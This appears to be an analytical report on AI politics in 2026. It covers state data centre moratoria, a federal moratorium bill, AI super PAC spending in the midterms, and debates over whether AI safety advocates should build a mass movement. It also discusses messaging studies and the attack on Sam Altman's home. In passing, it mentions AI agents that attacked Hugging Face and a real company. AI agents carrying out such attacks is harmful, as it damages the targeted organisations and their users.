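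Some data centre delays have causes other than protests. *AI populism's safety problem*, a spring 2026 edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the American data centres planned for that year would probably be delayed or cancelled, partly because electrical equipment was scarce. Developers can also move projects elsewhere. One withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away.

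### Maine's moratorium

Maine nearly became the first state to temporarily ban large new data centres. In April 2026 its Democratic legislature passed a moratorium on new sites using at least 20 megawatts of power, to last until November 2027 while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it. She said a pause was reasonable but wanted an exemption for a project with strong local support at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. Legislators fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override her veto.

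Campaigners in most places want their community to have the final say on data centres, and a statewide ban takes that power away from a town that wants one, such as Jay. A supporter of the ban could reply that neighbouring towns would share the higher electricity bills without getting the jobs or the tax revenue.

The veto may only have delayed the moratorium. In November Maine elected Hannah Pingree governor, and Ruddock lists her among the winners who had called for a pause on construction.

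### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive congresswoman from New York, tried to turn these local campaigns into national AI policy. They announced their AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The table, based largely on Transformer's account, lists the bill's main provisions.

| Provision | What it would do | Effect on catastrophic risk |
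|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stop the construction of new AI data centres across the country | Slows the growth of computing power; existing sites keep running |
| First condition for lifting it | Congress must pass a law ensuring that AI is "safe and effective" | Potentially large, but the bill defines neither word |
| Second condition | Congress must share out the economic gains from AI | None directly |
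| Third condition | Congress must stop AI from raising electricity and utility prices | None directly |
| Export restrictions | Keep AI computing hardware from countries without comparable protections | Makes it harder to move development abroad |

The ban would probably slow the largest companies, because they need more computing power to train bigger models and run more AI agents. But they could keep developing models in their existing data centres. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years the same machines could do work that would take eight times as many today. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran on existing computers.

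Companies could build elsewhere too. OpenAI had already announced a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that would use a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The export restrictions address this, but China increasingly makes its own chips. Transformer reported that Chinese manufacturers had 41 percent of their home market, and its editor, Shakeel Hashim, called the restrictions "at best a stopgap". He also complained that the bill had nothing on how to reach an international treaty. Sanders himself called for such a treaty later in the year.

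The best argument for the bill is that it would give AI companies a reason to accept safety rules. At present, they get most of what they want when Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium, deadlock would cost them money every month. However, they would also have a reason to push for the weakest law that anyone could describe as making AI "safe and effective". And a Congress with enough votes to stop all construction would probably have enough to regulate frontier models directly.

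Nobody expected the bill to pass in 2026, and one forecaster jokingly put its chances at "less than zero". According to Understanding AI, it could still give separate movements something to support together. Josh Hawley didn't endorse the bill but said its sponsors were responding to a "real concern".

### Whether safety is the junior partner

Hashim's larger worry was that people concerned about catastrophe are "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. He quoted the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argued that environmental and labour groups have more members and stronger lobbies, so they will win whenever the allies have to choose between priorities. For example, a company could satisfy many opponents of a data centre by offering to pay for its own power lines and hire union electricians, without doing any safety testing on its models.

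When the sponsors presented the bill, Sanders talked at length about human extinction. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. Hashim expected Sanders, who is 85, to hand leadership of the populist left to Ocasio-Cortez, and wondered whether the concern about catastrophe would last. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had accused established AI safety groups of "coziness" with AI development.

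A reader who writes the newsletter One Thousand Means replied to Hashim that Sanders brings trust, because people who think extinction warnings are marketing for AI companies know he is not trying to help those companies. The reader added that Sanders takes electricity bills and pollution seriously, so people who would ignore a safety researcher listen to him. The reader wanted safety groups to trade support with the populist left.

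Nobody seems to have measured whether Sanders changes minds about catastrophic risk. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating" to some people on the labour left. Sanders may therefore be losing some of his supporters' trust even as he brings the issue new listeners. But a few hundred safety protesters had little public support to lose, and Sanders's national following gave their argument an audience they could not have reached alone.

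### The super PACs

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

| Group | What it wants | Backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
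| Leading the Future | Light rules and preemption of state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman, Joe Lonsdale of Palantir | Had raised $125 million by early 2026; just over $20 million left in November |
| Innovation Council Action | Republicans who support fast AI development | David Sacks gave it his blessing | Planned to spend over $100 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic is a major donor | About $15 million on one House primary |
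| AnthroPAC | Donations to candidates of both parties | Anthropic employees, up to $5,000 each | Small by comparison |

*Sources: Stan, GZERO Media and Transformer. AnthroPAC is an ordinary corporate PAC and not a super PAC.*

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024. Part of that method is to back candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 of the 2026 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The easy wins let it advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. A high rate helps a super PAC mainly because legislators who fear its money may vote the way it wants even if it never spends for or against them. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10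 million for the general election on safe seats.

The industry's advertisements also tend not to discuss the industry itself. Weigel (2026) noticed in *The year tech started losing* that cryptocurrency and gambling companies ran advertisements about whatever voters already cared about. The attack ads about Alex Bores and Palantir were similarly about immigration enforcement, which was far more likely to anger Manhattan Democrats than his law on frontier models.

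*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that these groups began to change tactics near the end of the campaign because voters in both parties had turned against AI. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Bores, Allam and the problem of friendly money

Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The early attacks gave him a good populist story, because he could present himself as the target of what an analyst quoted by GZERO Media called "a small group of AI oligarchs". Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million for him, so most of the AI money in the race was spent supporting him.

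According to One Thousand Means, progressives who had liked Bores while OpenAI's allies were attacking him felt neutral about him once Anthropic's money arrived. One Thousand Means argues that Anthropic should have matched the other side dollar for dollar and stopped there. This is one writer's impression of people they know, and no poll seems to have tested it. It is plausible, though, because a candidate can't easily run against AI billionaires while an AI company pays for his advertisements.

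Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want it. It is also weak evidence of how much campaign spending affects elections, because Bores had $15 million in outside support against the $8 million spent attacking him. The industry could still claim a victory, because other legislators saw what might happen to a legislator who writes an AI law.

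The race in North Carolina's fourth district damaged relations between safety groups and progressives more directly. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam's challenge to Representative Valerie Foushee in the March Democratic primary. Foushee won narrowly, with support from a super PAC led by Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and helped found the Anthropic-backed network. One Thousand Means predicted that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Allam.

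Foushee's part in rejecting the June draft on preemption doesn't suggest that she began acting on behalf of the AI companies. But progressives objected mostly to an AI company helping to choose their representative at all, and that objection holds even if she votes well.

Others also objected to money from the AI industry. Ocasio-Cortez asked Democrats to refuse it, and several child safety groups left a coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. In North Carolina's first district, Democrats attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout simply for having an AI super PAC's support.

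The charge is effective partly because voters don't need to know anything about AI policy to believe it. *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reports a poll in which 65 percent of voters agreed that AI executives belong to "a corrupt elite". The statement also accused them of selling addictive products and manipulating politics, so some people may have agreed with only part of it. Still, a voter who believes AI executives are corrupt has little reason to distinguish between a company that wants audits and one that doesn't.

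### What voters did in November

The general election went badly for the industry's candidates. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the loser in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. Much of that money came from cryptocurrency, including most of the large sum spent against Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio.

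Public First celebrated the results as a crushing blow to opponents of regulation, but Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. If Republicans with pro-safety money also did badly, their party probably hurt them more than their donors did.

Democrats also took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states with many data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes "hard-line stances" against data centres in the winners' platforms. In Georgia, Democrats gained a third seat on the commission that regulates electricity companies, giving them control for the first time since 1996.

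Voters decided on data centres directly in dozens of local ballot measures. The election website Ballotpedia counted 41, of which the side favouring limits won 40, while Humans First, the conservative group led by Amy Kremer, counted 46 wins out of 47. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union added up 265,967 votes on such measures, 77 percent of them for restrictions. Those votes came from a tiny share of the more than 100 million people who vote in a modern midterm, and the measures were mostly in places where people had already organised against a project.

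### Whether AI changed how people voted

Democrats could have won both chambers even if no voter had thought about AI. The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections, and *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) also mentions high prices and the war in Iran, which affected the cost of petrol.

Polls give different impressions of how much data centres mattered to voters, depending on the question. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 percent of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote. A voter can call several things major factors, including some that only confirmed a choice they had already made. CBS also found that most Republicans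 opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Talking about data centres did not clearly help candidates either. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Campaigns may have used the subject more in difficult races, which would produce this pattern even if the advertisements worked. Reason suggests instead that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them.

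Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favouring rapid AI development. But Republicans who kept their seats may have had similar records, since Newsweek rated the average Republican in Congress as leaning in favour of data centres too.

The most useful evidence comes from comparing counties within the same state. Humans First examined 1,540 counties in 16 states and found that those with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards Democrats than those without, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). For example, if a state's counties without large data centres moved 8 points towards Democrats and those with them moved 10.2, 8 points would be the general swing against Trump's party and 2.2 would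 be the difference associated with data centres.

Data centres might still not be the cause, because developers don't choose counties at random. They need power lines, fast connections and large sites, often near growing suburbs where voters may have been leaving the Republicans for other reasons. Humans First made a more careful comparison among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points. After it accounted for past voting, population, race and other differences, counties with proposed data centres moved 1.1 points further towards Democrats than those without.

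The group also found that Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1 percent in strongly Republican counties with large data centres, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. In a county where Republicans would otherwise have received 10,000 votes, that is about 110 fewer votes. Perhaps these voters stayed at home because they were angry with their party but unwilling to vote for the other one.

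Humans First campaigns against data centres and wants Republicans to see them as a political threat, so an independent team should repeat its analysis. The group acknowledges in its memo that the analysis shows an association, not a cause. If the estimate is roughly right, data centres could have decided a few very close races, but they explain only a small part of a Democratic victory that extended to Texas and South Carolina.

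There is even less evidence that fear of frontier models changed votes. The exit polls and the county comparison concern data centres, and someone who opposes one locally may still use a chatbot every day. Newsweek's ratings suggest that politicians also treat the issues separately. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres.

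## Whether to build a mass movement or bargain among experts

Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote in November 2026, while protests by Americans who fear losing control of AI have never drawn more than a few hundred people. Safety advocates can try to bring their concern into the larger movement against data centres, or they can keep negotiating with officials and companies over the details of laws.

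So far AI safety advocates have mostly negotiated. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute. But Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who supports safety rules, has made the fullest case against a mass movement. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argued that such a movement would probably do more harm than good, and *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) extended the argument.

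### Whether a movement can keep up with the technology

Leicht thinks a popular movement needs a demand its members can keep for years. The Brexit campaign united people with very different grievances behind a single policy. AI safety has no such policy, because researchers keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement founded a few years ago might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Leicht considers both demands unworkable now, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

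Members also need to see that they are winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety campaigners have no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction, and what looks like a victory may be a setback. For example, a company that stops releasing its strongest model may keep using it internally, where outsiders can't see what it does.

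People who want to pause AI development argue that a demand to stop doesn't go out of date. They also ask supporters of testing and audits what should happen when a test shows that a model is too dangerous. If the answer is to stop, they would rather start building support for that now.

In a 2026 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, Leicht replied that people who agree on a pause would disagree about what to pause. Workers who fear replacement want to keep companies from using AI agents. They would have little reason to object if the laboratories kept developing stronger models in private, which is what many safety researchers fear most. He also doubts that any government would pass a law that crashed the stock market.

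Leicht is right about technical thresholds, but some general demands last longer. The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required outside audits, and Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan includes them too. A movement could have demanded independent testing for those two years. But legislators could satisfy that demand with a weak law, since supporters who want testing may not notice who chooses and pays the tester.

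### Who would control the movement

Few people join a protest because of a technical argument about loss of control, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or big companies. Leicht expects those causes to take over the movement, and he treats the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill as an early example. In his view, the anti-corporate left would have turned against AI anyway. Safety advocates sped this up, and in return got a bill that had almost no chance of passing and would not have done what they needed.

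Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite. Alexander McCoy of Humans First told the reporter that Congress will write AI laws whatever safety researchers do, and that organised groups will shape them. If safety researchers stay out of politics, he said, their concerns "will be left out". John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, said campaigners would have to take "side roads" through issues such as children and data centres. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a poll that Transformer cites, so campaigning on other issues would draw little attention away from it.

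Supporters of a pause add that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. They find Leicht's fear oddly specific, since it would come true only if safety advocates were strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. Leicht agrees that the movement will form anyway, but he thinks a small group can easily damage its own reputation without being able to change the direction of a much larger one.

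The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Protesters won many limits on data centres but hardly any rules on frontier models, as Leicht would expect. Yet Sanders seems to have moved towards the safety advocates. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. By September he was calling for a ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Nobody outside his office can say how much the meeting influenced him, but his apparent shift is evidence against the idea that a populist leader will always drop the concern about catastrophe.

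Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow aims. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children as well as on AI safety. Unions could campaign about work, and artists about copyright. Each group would know what its members wanted, so another cause would struggle to take it over, and its mistakes would not discredit safety researchers.

The proposed ban on state AI laws failed in 2025 when musicians, parents and state officials all defended their own interests. It is less clear how a coalition like this would produce a law on frontier models, because someone would still have to persuade the musicians to use their political influence to support a clause about bioweapons.

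### Whether organised support looks fake

Leicht believes the Senate rejected the 2025 ban partly because senators thought the public anger was real. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising right-wing populists, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as a paid campaign. He argues that 5,000 activists matter to a politician less for their votes than as a sign of how many other people feel the same way, and that they are a much weaker sign if donors recruited them.

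Some movement builders reply that votes count no matter who persuaded the voters. That is true on election day, but it doesn't help them with a senator who has to guess public opinion two years before the election.

Humans First later became a fair test of Leicht's warning. A loan from a safety organisation made the group easy for opponents to attack, and it ended up with little influence in the White House. But avoiding such money doesn't guarantee that a group will escape attack, as Renée DiResta's vaccine campaigners found.

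Legislators also have better evidence of public opinion now than they did in 2025. The local votes on data centres are harder to dismiss than a protest, because a donor who pays for advertising still can't buy a majority. But the votes were only about data centres, so a safety group that cited them as support for audits would be overstating what they show.

### Precision or pressure

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that AI policy becomes less precise once voters care a lot about AI. Voters will blame AI for rising unemployment or high prices whether or not it is the cause, and politicians will work it into arguments they were already making. Support for a bill may then depend more on the state of the economy than on what the bill would do.

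He accepts this drawback for some issues. Legislators would never quietly agree to large payments for displaced workers, so campaigners need public pressure. They should have good proposals ready before it arrives. Pressure is also useful for blocking measures such as the 2025 ban.

Leicht thinks frontier safety needs more care, because a badly designed rule could be worse than none. If a law made it very hard to release a powerful model but ignored what happened inside the laboratory, companies would have a reason to keep their best models to themselves. Thieves could still steal these models, and developers could still lose control of them. He would therefore leave the subject to negotiators working away from public attention.

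One objection to bargaining is that companies have no reason to compromise while they are getting what they want. SB 1047 exempted almost every startup, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and the governor vetoed it. Theda Skocpol similarly criticised environmental groups for bargaining with companies over cap and trade while neglecting to organise the public.

Leicht thinks this gives campaigners a rational reason to seek attention. He warns the industry that companies that refuse to bargain now may gain a few months without rules and then face much harsher ones. He also points out that safety groups have money and access to officials, unlike the activists who took on the tobacco industry.

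Leicht's reply concedes quite a lot, because if companies will bargain only out of fear of a populist backlash, the negotiators depend on the movement he advises them not to build. He could answer that the anger will come without their help, as it did in 2026, but then the negotiators have no influence over what the angry people demand.

Transformer suggests that campaigners could combine the two methods, as the British movement against slavery did when it lobbied Parliament while organising the public. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from how quickly the abolitionists changed people's minds, but changing the law took longer. Their founding committee met in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades, which is too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

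### The democratic objection

Leicht also suggests that industry and safety groups use their political spending to keep difficult AI questions out of public debate until at least the next presidential election. This would let a few well-funded people decide what everyone else argues about, a concern that he says "keeps me up, too". He answers that voters elect representatives to work out solutions and can judge the results afterwards.

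Part of this is ordinary representative government. Nobody expects a referendum on audit procedures, and legislators often draft bills in private before defending them in public. Paying politicians to talk about something else is harder to justify, because voters can't judge a politician's record on a subject both sides have kept out of the campaign. If the arrangement became known, it would also confirm Sanders and Bannon's claim that a few rich people are deciding AI's future among themselves.

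The quiet period may already be over. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the midterms might still be fairly quiet on AI, but candidates attacked the tech industry in well over a hundred races. He also doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, which was more accurate, since most of the advertisements concerned bills and data centres.

He thought awareness among senior officials might be enough to produce good safety policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had become involved after new models showed alarming hacking abilities. But officials' alarm is a weak basis for policy if they answer to a president who can be talked out of an order by phone and who has since called the danger a hoax.

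### An experiment with political speeches

Both sides assume that raising the subject of AI makes people more willing to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of an invented politician's three short speeches about automation, AI and work, or no speech at all. Those who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could go on.

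The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether respondents would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches. One favoured promoting the technology, another favoured protecting workers from it, and the third favoured both.

| Speech | What the politician said | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
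| None | – | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | AI will create jobs, and government should promote it | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | The effects are uncertain, and government should promote AI and protect workers | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | AI will cost jobs and enrich tech tycoons, and government should protect workers | +6.7 points | No significant change |

*The last three rows show differences from the group that read no speech. Source: Battiston and colleagues.*

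Only two of the speeches reduced the potential for mobilisation, though the paper's subtitle says that politicising AI does so. The pessimistic speech, which was closest to what campaigners say, made people more likely to want government action and left their willingness to sign roughly unchanged.

The fall after the optimistic speech came mainly from fewer people choosing the petition to protect workers, which makes sense, since someone who has just read that AI will create good jobs has less reason to sign it. The balanced speech mostly reduced support for the optimistic petition. Neither result shows that warning people about AI discourages them from taking part in politics.

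A bigger concern for campaigners is how few people acted. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign, but only 320 people signed on the website, around 3 percent of the sample and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said yes. The link came at the end of the survey, so some may have wanted to finish. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the table shows only what people said they would do. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

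A result about jobs may not apply to AI safety. People may gain or lose from AI at work, and some may hesitate to sign because they don't know which will happen to them. Almost nobody expects to gain from a catastrophe, so people may be more willing to sign a safety petition, although many find the danger too remote to think about. The invented politician also had no party, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Republicans would react to a Democrat. The experiment took place well before AI agents attacked a real company and the heads of leading laboratories asked for a slowdown.

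### Jobs, children and extinction

If campaigners address the public, they have to choose what to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

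Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six topics overall. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They have an interest in finding that public campaigns can work if campaigners choose the right words. But they write as members of the AI safety community and want rules that prevent human extinction, so they are not trying to play down that risk.

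The method forces people to rank messages, so it can't show how many would act on any of them, or even whether the top message persuades many people and the bottom one persuades none. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also lower the whole theme's result, as happened with mental health, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

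People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits the Battiston experiment, in which a gloomy speech about work didn't make people more willing to sign. Jobs may be the best subject for getting people's attention but not for getting them to act. Children may be a more promising subject, because a parent can't protect a child from a chatbot by retraining.

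Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree with Leicht, since they also advise against a movement focused narrowly on AI safety. They hope that anger about familiar harms will lead to laws useful against larger ones. If a teenager's suicide leads legislators to require testing of AI models before release, the same testers could later look for dangerous abilities. But the researchers acknowledge that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. A company could obey an age limit without checking whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

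### Radical groups and moderate ones

A movement also attracts people its moderate members would rather not be associated with. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that overall support rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has a reason to publicise the result.

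Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) looked for its cause in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. In one, participants read about one group and then about a moderate climate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at cars, and its goal was either to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or to end their use within one.

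People who read about the stone-throwers rated their support for the moderate group at 73 out of 100, compared with 69 among those who read about the marchers. The violence made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. The goal of the stone-throwers or marchers made no significant difference. In the other experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics also helped the moderates slightly. In both experiments, radical tactics badly hurt the group that used them.

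Other researchers have not found the same benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared people's reactions to different protest actions and found that extreme ones reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and made people less willing to join the movement. They did not increase support for a moderate group. In a survey experiment by Philippe Joly, people disliked climate blockades but did not significantly change their views of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from two smaller studies in Australia and Britain. Radical tactics clearly make the people who use them unpopular, but any benefit to moderates is small, if it exists at all.

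Supporters of a pause sometimes hope that their demand will make audits look modest, but in the American experiments a radical goal on its own had almost no effect. PauseAI has a radical goal but moderate tactics, since it forbids its members to break the law. It probably neither helps nor harms the public's view of groups that want audits. Legislators may react differently, because a senator who fears a ban could accept an audit bill as the lesser evil.

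The benefit also depends on the public seeing the groups as separate. Simpson and colleagues expect it to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convince people that the radicals and moderates are one group. Leicht thinks this would happen in AI safety because the same funders might support both. David Sacks has already shown how easily a critic can use such links. No experiment seems to have tested how people react when they learn that a radical and a moderate group share a donor, so how much it would matter is a guess.

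Friends of the Earth also benefited because most British people had heard of it. Few Americans could name an AI safety organisation. If the first one they hear about is blocking a road, they have no moderate group to compare it with.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that the man had written about the risk of extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

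The attack doesn't seem to have reduced support for AI rules, though Leicht had warned that opponents would blame the whole field for a movement's worst members. By May the White House was negotiating its order on model testing, and in June most Republicans and Democrats still wanted the government to review the most advanced models. Many social media users joked about the attack or praised it, while people in AI safety were appalled. Such comments are a poor guide to public opinion, and no pollster seems to have asked about trust in AI safety groups before and after the attack.

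Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better option than throwing petrol bombs, and notes that decades of climate protest led to few attacks on oil executives. That may be right in general, but the accused man had already found a peaceful group and, if the charges are true, it did not keep him from violence.

Moderate groups can at least act quickly when their own staff say something dangerous. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

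The criminal case may also complicate any political reading of the attack. New details about the accused man's mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).
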